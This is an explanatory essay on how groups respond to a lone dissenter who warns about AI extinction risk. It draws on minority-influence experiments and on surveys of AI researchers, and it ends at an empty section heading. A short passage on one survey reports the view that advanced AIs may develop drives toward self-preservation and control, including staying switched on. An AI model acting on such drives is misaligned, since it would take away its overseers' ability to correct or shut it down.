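# How audiences respond when a lone dissenter warns about AI risk

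## Who counts as a lone dissenter about AI risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Experts disagree unusually widely about how likely this is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

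Because opinion is this scattered, a person who warns about AI will often face listeners who do not share the worry. Social psychologists have studied that situation for more than half a century, mostly using topics unrelated to AI, such as the colour of a slide or the verdict in a mock trial. They call it minority influence when one person or a few people change the majority's views.

A lone dissenter is one person who openly rejects a view that the rest of a group holds or appears to hold. The dissent must be open because silent disagreement gives the others nothing to respond to. The definition includes apparent agreement because people mostly infer what a group thinks from the members who talk, and among AI researchers those members may be a poor sample. Tech Brew (2025) quotes researchers who ran a large survey of the field and who complain that its wide range of views is "drowned out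 by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Someone who warns about AI risk can therefore look alone even when several others in the group quietly agree.

### One warner, several groups

Whether someone counts as a lone dissenter depends on the group they are compared with. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. He can look like a lone dissenter when compared with his employer, but other people at AI companies have also voiced concern about AI risk. Another senior Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to the CBS News article *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026),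 a statement about the "real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

The signatories did not mention extinction. They asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, which is much milder than quitting. They are also a minority of the staff at companies with many thousands of employees. Still, others shared Coxon's worry, and Coxon stood out more for acting on it.

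Outside the industry, someone who warns about AI risk is in the majority, at least on the broad point. In one poll, most Americans saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity (covered in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026). In another, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (covered in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026).

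### How AI researchers' estimates spread

AI researchers as a profession are a broader group than the warner's colleagues and a narrower one than the public. The best-known evidence on their views is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). Of these, 1,321 were asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

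A mean three times the median suggests that a minority with very high estimates pulls the average up. The median is also less solid than it looks, because 47% of respondents to the same question gave at least 10%. If three or four more in every hundred had done so, the median would have been 10%. A second version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. In that version, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be the higher of the two. Different people answered each version, and chance could produce a gap of that size, but a researcher who writes 5% and one who writes 10% may not disagree.

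Several researchers objected to the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same 5% median. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

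These replies deal fairly well with the worry about who answered. They do not address Dietterich's other complaint, that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before writing down a number. That is a serious problem for forecasting, but it matters less for identifying a dissenter, which only requires knowing what the rest of the group thinks, whether or not they have thought about it carefully.

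Whether AI researchers appear worried about extinction depends on how the question is asked. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports on a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and concludes that existential threat was not their top worry. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own. Both results could still be right, because the same person can name misinformation as their biggest worry and give extinction a 5% probability. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A dissenter who warns such people about extinction is raising a risk they seldom mention, though many of them give it a probability well above zero.

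They may also have a low opinion of people who raise it. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. "To a large extent", said 44%, and another 11% said "almost entirely". So a field in which the typical member gives extinction a 5% chance also contains a majority who think that other people's fears rest largely on error. (The question did not specify whose fears, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind.)

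These answers date from 2023, and AI has changed enormously since, though *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses them as its human comparison. The most useful newer figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, practised forecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or beats the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Neither figure is comparable with the 2023 ones, because a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity and still fall far short of extinction.

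The institute's figures also show that experts were more worried than the public about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median member of the public gave it 35%.

Researchers may have moved further on what to do. In 2023, 5% told Grace and colleagues that "much slower" progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 30% chose "somewhat slower". By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but if the newer result is roughly right, a researcher who calls for a slowdown is no longer dissenting from the profession.

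### Two clusters of belief

Field wanted to find out what explained the disagreement. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses (roughly 10%). He then looked at which beliefs went together. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and believe that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

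Experts' answers could be correlated because they fall into two camps or because their views range smoothly from relaxed to alarmed. Still, the clusters suggest that a listener who rejects a dissenter's warning is probably rejecting both the dissenter's view of what AI is and their estimate of how likely the harm is.

Field also found that many respondents knew little about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with quite different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Many arguments for AI catastrophe start from this idea, but only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (His abstract gives the 21% as the share who had "heard of" the idea, which understates how many had.) Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about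 5% of the variation in their answers. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But worry could as easily lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature. His sample also included some safety researchers, ten at most, whose work explains both their knowledge of the terms and their worries.

About 77% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think the alarm is excessive and still want somebody to work on the problem.

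How alone a warner is therefore depends on the exact claim as well as the group:

| Claim | Who answered | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| If machines outperform people at every task, an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 5% likely | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 58% |
| An outcome as bad as extinction is at least 10% likely | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 38% to 51%, depending on wording |
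| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | Computational linguists, 2022 (cited by Grace and colleagues) | 36% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | AI experts (Field) | 43% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | US voters, 2023 (cited by Kestin and Soares) | 70% |
| The same | Harvard undergraduates, 2024 (cited by Kestin and Soares) | About 40% |

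Even among experts, whether someone counts as a dissenter depends on the group they are compared with. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. An estimate of 5% is ordinary at a machine learning conference but about thirteen times the superforecasters' median.

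### What a group can do with a warning

Suppose an engineer tells a team of ten that the system they are building could cause a catastrophe. There are at least five ways to judge whether the warning worked, and they can give different results.

The most visible response is public agreement, meaning what the others say aloud in front of their colleagues. Private belief is what they would say if nobody could trace the answer to them. A team might reject the warning in the meeting but worry about it privately, or agree in the meeting and believe none of it. The warning has backfired if it leaves the team privately less worried than it would have been without it.

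The engineer may also change opinions on related matters that never came up. A colleague who still thinks extinction is absurd might start to favour outside audits, or become warier of letting the system run unattended. Psychologists call this indirect change, and a study that measures only opinions about the original claim will miss it.

Another kind of response is priority or action, meaning whether people think the problem deserves effort and whether they do anything about it. People can give priority to a risk they consider less likely than not, and they can also believe in a risk without acting on it. Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard book talk about AI extinction, with separate questions about probability, confidence and priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but only 57% put its probability at 40% or higher, so at least 36%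 wanted to prioritize a risk they put below 40%. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes AI researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

Last, the team may respond to the engineer as a person, either by coming to respect them or by deciding they are naive or tiresome and no longer listening. Lowering one's opinion of a dissenter instead of considering the message is called derogation. Field remarks that online argument about AI risk has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Listeners can use such labels to dismiss a warning without finding anything wrong with it.

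### Information and norms

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people move towards what others say. One is informational influence, in which people treat another person's opinion as evidence because that person may know something they don't. The other is normative influence, in which people go along because they want the group's approval or fear the consequences of standing apart, and they can do this without changing their minds.

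The nine colleagues in the example have both normative and informational influence over the engineer. The engineer has hardly any normative influence over them, since agreeing with one outsider wins them no approval and may lose them some. Any effect the engineer has must come mainly from information, or from the thinking that the disagreement provokes, so there is good reason to look for it in anonymous answers before a show of hands.

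Listeners judge how informative a warning is by what they think the speaker knows. Someone who works inside an AI company may have seen things that outsiders have not, and given Field's figures on instrumental convergence, many machine learning experts have not encountered some of the main arguments. But the safety researchers in his sample were less familiar than other respondents with some technical ideas in machine learning, so an engineer in the audience might reasonably conclude that the speaker is the one missing something. Whether audiences give expert disagreement the weight it deserves as evidence is a separate question.

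Norms differ between groups, and academic AI values rigorous present results over predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces this norm to the "AI winters", periods when researchers had a bad reputation for making futuristic promises they could not keep. A person who talks about extinction in that field therefore disagrees with colleagues and also breaks a rule about what serious people discuss. Colleagues may disapprove of the rule-breaking even if they privately put the chance of extinction at 10%.

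Social pressure can also favour the warner. People who have just heard a talk about AI extinction may feel they ought to report more concern, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge about their own audience. Their anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, because attendees still knew what the speaker hoped to hear.

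## Can one consistent person change a majority's mind?

Laboratory experiments suggest that a dissenter who never wavers can move a majority a little, often more on related questions than on the one in dispute. But there is little evidence on lone dissenters, because the classic experiments mostly used two. Those experiments also asked people to name the colour of a slide rather than assess a risk.

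Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, trace this research to the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, who asked how, in science, a person with no authority or credibility sometimes convinces everyone else. Earlier experiments, most famously Solomon Asch's, had set one person against a unanimous group and counted how often that person gave in. They could not explain how Galileo or the suffragettes won people over. Moscovici proposed that dissenters can make up for small numbers by how they behave, above all by being consistent, which means holding the same position over time and, where there are several dissenters, agreeing with one another.

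### The blue-green experiments

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) ran the founding experiment. Groups of six people took a colour vision test, which showed the whole group that everyone's eyesight was normal. They then named aloud the colours of a series of slides, which were all blue and varied only in brightness. In the experimental groups, four people were genuine participants and two were confederates following the experimenters' script. The confederates called every slide green in some groups, and two-thirds of the slides green and the rest blue in others. A control condition had six genuine participants, who answered privately.

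Butera and colleagues report that participants said "green" on 8.42% of trials when the confederates said it every time, 1.25% when the confederates wavered, and 0.25% in the control condition. tutor2u's *Minority Influence*, a set of teaching notes, describes 36 slides, so 8.42% would be about three "green" answers per participant.

In their abstract, Moscovici and his co-authors conclude that a minority's consistent style "insures the adoption of their point of view". That is far too strong, since more than nine in ten of the participants' answers were still "blue". The difference between the consistent and wavering pairs is more impressive. The wavering pair said "green" two-thirds as often as the consistent pair, so if each "green" had been equally influential, about 5.6% of participants' answers to the wavering pair would have been "green", but only 1.25% were. Participants must have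 been responding to something besides how often they heard the word.

Afterwards the participants took what they believed was an unrelated test, in which each person, alone, named the colours of discs from the blue-green part of the spectrum. Those who had sat with the consistent pair called some discs green that people usually see as closer to blue. Participants who had never said "green" in the group were more likely to do this than those who had. This suggested that the minority had changed how people saw colour, including people who had refused to go along in public. But the researchers later conceded that the word "green" may simply have come to mind more easily after people had heard it dozens of times.

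Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, compared minorities with majorities. In the new majority conditions, four confederates faced two participants. Butera and colleagues give these percentages:

| Confederates in the group of six | What they called the blue slides | Green answers from participants, 1969 | Green answers from participants, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Always green | 8.42% | 10.07% |
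| Two | Green on some trials | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four | Always green | Not tested | 40.16% |
| Four | Green on some trials | Not tested | 12.07% |

A consistent majority drew four times as many green answers as a consistent minority, and an inconsistent majority drew slightly more than the consistent minority. Being in the majority evidently does more than being consistent to get people to agree aloud. But on the private colour test afterwards, only participants who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group.

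A dissenter can be consistent without always repeating the same answer. Butera and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki in which participants named the colours of bright and dim slides and could give more than one colour for each. Some confederates said "green" every time. Others said "green" to the bright slides and "green-blue" to the dim ones, or the reverse. The confederates who varied their answers with the brightness came across as more confident and had more influence than those who always said "green". So a dissenter can probably change an answer without seeming to waver, if listeners can see why it changed. An AI researcher who raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after one finding and lowers it after another may not lose influence.

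### One dissenter or two?

The researchers deliberately used two confederates. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, explain that participants could have dismissed a single person who called a blue slide green as eccentric or confused about the task. When two people independently say the same thing, it is harder to attribute it to their personalities, and participants have to consider that something about the slide might explain it. An engineer who alone warns a team of ten about catastrophe has the same problem as a single confederate, because the other nine can attribute the warning to the engineer's personality.

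Moscovici and his colleague Claude Faucheux proposed the opposite, that one dissenter could be more influential than several, because one person can be consistent more easily than a group can. Someone who stands alone also attracts more attention, and looks more committed for having risked rejection. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) contrasted this argument with an experiment by Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott (1977), in which six participants judged blue slides alongside one, two, three or four confederates who called every slide "blue-green".

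Participants gave more "blue-green" answers with one, two, three or four confederates than in a control group with none. Three confederates had significantly more influence than one or two, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lone dissenter has the advantage. Adding a fourth made no significant difference.

This is the most direct evidence here that one consistent person can change what a majority says, but it has two weaknesses. The dissenter called blue slides "blue-green" rather than green, a milder disagreement that asked less of the majority. Participants also answered aloud, so as soon as one of them switched, the rest heard another person agree with the dissenter. Latane and Wolf point out that this makes the effect of each group size impossible to estimate precisely.

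Moscovici and Personnaz later used a single confederate in the experiments on after-images described below. Each participant sat with one woman who called every blue slide green. Green answers rose by about 5%, but all of them came from roughly five of the 36 participants who heard her, so most people never answered green aloud. She was not quite alone, because the experimenter had told participants that some earlier volunteers had also seen green.

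### Conversion theory

Moscovici explained these results with conversion theory, which holds that majorities and minorities make people think about different things. Suppose several people around you call a blue slide green. You wonder why you don't see what they see, so you compare your answer with theirs and perhaps go along with them. Psychologists call this social comparison. You think mostly about the other people and hardly at all about the slide, so you go back to seeing blue once they leave.

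Now suppose a minority gives the odd answer. At first you think they are wrong. If they keep giving it and seem sure of themselves, you may start to wonder whether they are right and look harder at the slide to check, a process called validation. You still avoid saying "green", because that would make you openly deviant too. But because you have been trying to see what the minority sees, you may begin to see it later, when you are alone. Moscovici called this conversion, by analogy with religious conversion, and thought it could happen without the person noticing.

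Some experiments on more serious subjects fit the theory. In a 1985 study by Personnaz and Guillon, which Butera and colleagues describe, three participants who supported abortion rights discussed the issue with one confederate who opposed abortion rights. In another condition, one such participant faced three opponents. The researchers played recordings of the discussions back to participants and asked what they had been thinking and feeling at each stage. Participants' negative thoughts turned increasingly to the content of the argument when they faced a lone opponent, and to the relationship when they faced three.

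So one person can get a group to think about an issue, but it is less clear whether that helps the dissenter. The result concerned negative thoughts, and people who concentrate on an argument they dislike may well be working out what is wrong with it.

Tafani and colleagues found changes in belief that lasted longer. In 2003 they exposed participants to a majority or a minority with an unusual definition of a drug. More participants went along with the majority at least once, but only the minority changed the core of how participants thought about drugs. In a second study, that change was still there ten days later.

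### The after-image experiments

Moscovici and Personnaz wanted to show that a minority could change perception itself, and they used after-images to test this. If you stare at a coloured patch and then look at a white screen, you briefly see the complementary colour. Blue leaves a yellow-orange after-image and green leaves a red-purple one. Their participants did not know this, so they could not adjust their reports to suit the confederate.

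Participants first judged the colour of the slide and its after-image privately. The experimenter then told some of them that 81.8% of earlier volunteers had seen green, which put the confederate in the majority, and told others that only 18.2% had. In the public phase that followed, the confederate called every slide green. Participants then made two more rounds of private judgements, the first with the confederate still in the room and the second after she had left. If they had really begun to see green, their after-images should have moved towards red-purple.

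Participants' ratings shifted toward purple only when the confederate represented a minority, and the shift was clearest after she had left. In the second of the two experiments, the average rating in the minority condition rose from 5.10 to 6.59 on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple. In the majority condition it fell from 5.06 to 4.71. Each condition had only 14 participants.

The first experiment was larger but harder to interpret, because its scores were relative to the average of all participants in each phase. A rise in one condition therefore required a fall in another. The minority condition rose while the majority and control conditions fell, but it is impossible to tell from these scores which conditions actually changed.

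Other researchers soon tried to repeat the finding, and Butera and colleagues review their attempts. Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) found the shift after exposure to a majority as well as a minority, which removes the contrast that conversion theory depends on. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980) tested only minorities and found the shift only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Those participants may have looked at the slide more carefully, an explanation that the psychologist Robin Martin tested in 1995. The original slide let through a good deal of green light, so anyone who examined it closely might have seen a greener after-image. Martin reasoned that if closer attention explained the shift, a pure blue slide should move the after-image the opposite way. It did, whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority.

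Five more experiments followed. Martin (1998), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, found that after-images drifted towards red-purple within each round of judgements, whichever side the confederate was on. A shift between rounds appeared only when participants made more judgements after the influence than before it. Martin concluded that the method was doubtful as a test of conversion theory. (The number of judgements cannot be the whole story, because Moscovici and Personnaz's second experiment had five in every round. But that experiment involved 28 people.)

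Moscovici and Personnaz answered Doms and Van Avermaet in a note added to their own paper. They reasonably argued that the confederate's departure might have had an effect of its own. They also argued that even a complete refutation would not show that majorities and minorities work in the same way, because "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality". This is a poor defence, since their own finding came from a laboratory. Given the replications, the claim that a lone dissenter can change what people literally see is unreliable.

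### What 97 experiments show together

Conversion theory also predicts, more broadly, that minorities mainly change private views and majorities mainly change public ones. This prediction does not depend on after-images. Wendy Wood and colleagues tested it in 1994 with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises the findings.

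People who heard a minority's message moved towards its position by a small to moderate amount, compared with people who heard no message. They moved about as much when answering privately as in front of the minority. The effect was larger on indirect measures, where people did not realize that their answers were related to the message. For example, if the minority had argued that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, researchers might ask whether individuals are. The 1994 analysis also found that minorities had more influence when participants saw them as especially consistent.

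Majorities had more influence than minorities on the direct measures, both public and private, but the two did not differ on the indirect measures. So conversion theory is right that minorities can have effects that people do not openly acknowledge, but wrong that majorities cannot.

These results also suggest that anonymous voting is less useful than one might expect. If people rejected a dissenter's view in public only because they feared disapproval, they should accept it more readily on a secret ballot, but in these experiments they mostly didn't. Wood and colleagues infer that people don't want to side with a deviant minority even in their own minds. Their evidence is that the gap between direct and indirect influence appeared when the minority belonged to an unusual social group, but disappeared when the experimenters described the minority only by a number, such as 18% of the population.

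In the engineer's case, then, an anonymous poll on whether the system could cause a catastrophe may find no more change in opinion than a show of hands would. Questions on related matters, such as outside audits, might find more.

A 1987 experiment by Pérez and Mugny illustrates indirect influence on a subject people care about. Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, describe how 165 Spanish schoolgirls, most of them opposed to abortion, read a strong message in favour of it. The message did not clearly change their views on abortion, but when it came from other women, they became more liberal about contraception, which it had not mentioned. Alvaro and Crano add that when a minority does change the disputed view itself, the change often appears only later. An audience's answers straight after a talk may therefore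 not show the speaker's full effect.

### Social impact theory

Latane and Wolf saw no need for separate processes. In their social impact theory, majorities and minorities influence people in the same way, but majorities have more of what produces influence. A group's influence depends on its members' strength (their status, power or ability), their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and their number. These factors multiply, so an extra person adds more influence if the group's members are respected and nearby.

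Each extra person also adds less than the one before. If strength and immediacy stay fixed, the theory gives the influence *I* of *N* people as

*I* = *sN*^*t*

where *s* is the influence of one person in that situation and *t* is a number below 1. Latane and Wolf estimated both from an experiment in which high school students heard between one and seven confederates give wrong answers. The best fit was *s* = 14 with *t* close to one half, so that influence grows roughly with the square root of the number of people. One confederate would draw the wrong answer on 14% of trials, two on about 20% and four on 28%.

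Suppose that in the team of ten, one engineer warns of catastrophe, eight colleagues disagree and a newcomer is undecided. Under the theory, the net influence on the newcomer is the larger influence minus the smaller. The engineer pulls with a force of 14 and the eight colleagues with 14 × √8, or about 40, which leaves a net pull of 26 towards the majority. If one of the eight changes sides, the forces become 20 and 37, and the net pull drops to 17. With four dissenters against five, it is about 3. The units mean little here because the 14 comes from a quite different task, but the relative change is informative, with a first ally cutting the majority's lead by about a third.

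A dissenter whose opinion carried about 2.8 times the weight of a typical colleague's would balance all eight colleagues.

People already in the majority are harder to persuade because they share the pressure, so the theory divides the dissenters' influence by that of the listener's own side. One engineer facing nine committed colleagues would have an effect of 14 ÷ √9, or about 4.7, on each of them. Two engineers facing eight would have an effect of 7 on each.

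The same formula gives 9.9% for two consistent confederates facing four participants, close to the 8.42% and 10.07% found in the blue-green experiments, though the match may be luck. For four confederates facing two participants, it gives 19.8%, about half of what Moscovici and Lage found.

Latane and Wolf's theory explains the wavering pair less well. In the 1969 experiment, the consistent minority drew nearly seven times as many green answers as the inconsistent one, even though both had the same number of people, in the same room, with the same status. Saying that wavering reduces a person's strength would still leave consistency as most of the explanation. Latane and Wolf do say that their model covers how much influence occurs and leaves the process to other theories. The curve is also in some doubt. Butera and colleagues note that later research found curves of this kind fitted no better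 than a straight line, except in studies with very specific features.

Moscovici's theory implies that the engineer should hold firm even if nobody agrees at first, while Latane and Wolf's model suggests that the engineer should spend the time finding a second dissenter. The 1977 experiment with one to four confederates gives some support to both, since one confederate had an effect and three had a larger one.

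### From coloured slides to forecasts

The blue-green percentages can't serve as estimates of how many people a warning about AI will persuade. The confederates were wrong, and participants could see that by looking at the slide. Listeners can't check a warning about 2050 that way. This might make the warning easier to accept, because they can't refute it on the spot. But it also means they can't re-examine the thing being judged, which conversion theory predicts they would do, and have only the arguments to consider.

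The confederates offered no arguments and only repeated "green". Alvaro and Crano consider this the main limit of the early research, because persuasion on a serious issue usually requires people to work through reasons. The 8% therefore measures the effect of repeating a false claim without argument, and someone with good reasons might be much more persuasive.

A minority's influence could depend heavily on whether listeners believe that one side must have made a mistake. In a 1984 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, Mugny had participants judge the lengths of lines after hearing a majority or a minority disagree with them. Normally the minority had only a latent effect, as conversion theory predicts. But when Mugny told some participants that the task involved optical illusions, the majority changed both their open answers and their underlying judgements, while the minority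 changed neither. These participants apparently assumed that the illusions had fooled the minority.

Many AI researchers may hear warnings about extinction in a similar way, since most of those surveyed in 2023 attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely to misunderstanding. Researchers who assume a dissenter is confused have little reason to reconsider the issue, however consistently the dissenter repeats the warning.

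Expertise could work in the dissenter's favour. Wood and colleagues note that psychologists often define a minority as having no special competence or status, to separate the effect of small numbers from the effect of expertise. A researcher who resigns from an AI company is both in the minority and an expert. In the terms of social impact theory, that person has more strength than a confederate in a colour experiment, so the laboratory results may understate the researcher's influence.

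The experiments are also very short, whereas Moscovici wanted to explain how societies change, which takes years and involves a majority that argues back. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, complains that researchers mostly abandoned that question to study how individuals respond to a message. She cites climate change as a threat that only a few people recognized at first, while others ridiculed or dismissed them. It is a fair example of what a minority can achieve, but we can't infer much from it about how often minorities succeed, because those that failed are much easier to forget.

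Prislin interprets the experiments as showing that minorities can influence majorities, but only in a narrow range of circumstances. She counts 238 studies from 1960 to 2011 and only 33 more by the end of 2020. Most of the research therefore predates the spread of preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. There appears to be no preregistered replication of the blue-green experiments. One is needed at least as much for the findings on indirect influence, because a researcher who measures several related attitudes has several chances to find one that changed. Without a plan fixed in advance, it is hard to tell a real effect from chance.

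## What makes a group listen to a dissenter, and what makes it turn against one?

Dissenters usually have to be consistent to have much influence, but those who never give way can seem stubborn or slightly odd, which gives listeners an excuse to ignore them. Dissenters tend to do better if they hold firm on the main point, compromise on smaller ones, and belong to the group they are criticising. Groups turn against people who threaten something the members care about, or whose stand makes the others feel accused. Even then, a group may reject the dissenter but accept part of the message.

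### Firm or rigid?

According to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, consistency matters less than how the majority interprets it. Russ (1987), in *Active Minorities and Social Influence*, describes an early experiment by Moscovici and Faucheux that illustrates this. Groups of four or five people looked at drawings and said whether they preferred the size, colour, shape or line. One confederate always answered "colour", and the others chose colour more often than a control group did. In a later version, an assistant wrote everyone's answers on a large board, which made the confederate's consistency obvious. This time, "colour" answers became less common in the second half of the 64 trials. Participants seem to have rejected the confederate once the confederate's answers appeared unrelated to the drawings.

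Varying the answer at random doesn't solve the problem. Russ reports that in the 1974 experiment with bright and dim slides, confederates who switched between "green" and "green-blue" at random had less influence than those who matched the names to the slides' brightness.

Butera and colleagues review a series of experiments on political issues in which Gabriel Mugny separated consistency from rigidity. Participants read texts from groups with unpopular views, such as ecologists, antimilitarists and xenophobes. Rigid groups said they were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while flexible groups were "rather" in favour on some. Readers thought the two equally consistent but could tell which was more rigid. The flexible groups generally had more influence on people's openly expressed views on the issue, but the two had about equal influence on indirect measures.

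Butera and colleagues give the direction of these results but not their size. The comparison is also uneven, because "rather in favour" is a milder position than "absolutely in favour". Some of the flexible groups' advantage may have come from asking readers to change their views less.

In some of the experiments, rigidity did the most harm when readers could attribute it to the psychology of the group's members, and this is easiest when the dissenter is alone.

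Mugny's theory was that a majority contains two audiences, the people who set the rules and the much larger population that lives by them. Dissenters have to be unyielding towards the rule-makers, or nobody will see them as offering an alternative, but they should negotiate with everyone else. In an AI company, this might mean refusing to let executives water down a warning while taking other engineers' objections seriously. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, drawing on Mugny's work with Stamos Papastamou, similarly advises dissenters to be absolutely consistent about the core argument and reasonable about less critical issues. For someone who warns of catastrophe, the core argument might be that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, while the expected date of the catastrophe could be negotiable.

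### When to concede

Charlan Nemeth tested concessions more directly with only one dissenter. Groups of four had to agree on compensation for the victim of a ski-lift accident, and one member was a confederate who argued for a low sum, according to tutor2u. The others hardly changed their positions when the confederate refused to compromise. They became more willing to compromise when the confederate accepted a slightly higher sum, according to SimpleStudy's *Minority Influence Including Commitment, Consistency (OCR A-Level Psychology)*, a set of revision notes.

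The concession has to come late to win people over. In a 1987 version of the negotiation, Nemeth and Brilmayer found that a confederate who gave ground near the end influenced the others, while one who gave ground early seemed to have given in to pressure. By the end of a discussion, listeners have watched the dissenter resist pressure and know which points the dissenter won't give up. They may also feel they owe something in return.

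That last possibility limits what we can learn from the experiment about warnings. People can compromise with someone on a payment without believing them. If an engineer asks for a six-month delay and settles for one month, the rest of the team may have agreed without raising their estimate of the risk.

Russ used Nemeth's case in a mock jury to test how far a dissenter should stand from the majority. Each jury had four or five genuine participants and one confederate, who proposed a sum either close to theirs or far from it. The confederate had the most influence when the sum was close and the jury had to be unanimous, and the least when the sum was close and a majority vote was enough. A distant sum had intermediate influence under either rule. Perhaps a group that needs everyone's consent will make a small concession to get it, while a group that can outvote a dissenter sees no reason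 to address a small disagreement. If so, an engineer will gain little by moderating a warning when the manager can go ahead anyway.

### Idiosyncrasy credits

A dissenter's earlier conduct can also make a group more willing to listen. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people build up "idiosyncrasy credits" with a group by following its norms and being good at its work, and use them up when they break a norm. A respected member can therefore say something that would discredit a newcomer. Hollander tested the idea in 1960 with a confederate who was unusually good at a group task but broke the agreed procedures. The confederate had more influence after following the procedures for a while than after breaking them from the start.

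This seems to contradict Moscovici, whose confederates disagreed from the first slide. But those confederates were strangers to the participants, whereas colleagues have a history. That history can be awkward for someone who warns about AI, because they earned their credit while helping to build what they now call dangerous. Others may reasonably ask why they didn't speak up sooner.

Several newer experiments also suggest that standing matters. *Norm violators as threats and opportunities* (Levine and Marques, 2016) summarises them briefly, without sample or effect sizes. Kane and Rink studied newcomers who proposed a new way of doing a group's task. Those who expected to stay did better with pronouns that included them in the group, such as "we", than with pronouns that set them apart. The wording made no such difference for temporary newcomers.

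The standing of whoever defends the majority view also matters. Pinto and colleagues asked people to judge a full member of their group who rejected one of its norms, and another person who upheld it. When the upholder was also a full member, participants judged the deviant harshly and strongly endorsed the norm. When the upholder was only a marginal member, they were least harsh on the deviant and gave the deviant's position the most support. The response to a warning may therefore depend partly on who answers it. An engineer who warns about AI risk would probably be judged less harshly if a new recruit dismissed the warning than if the team's most admired member did.

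### The leniency contract

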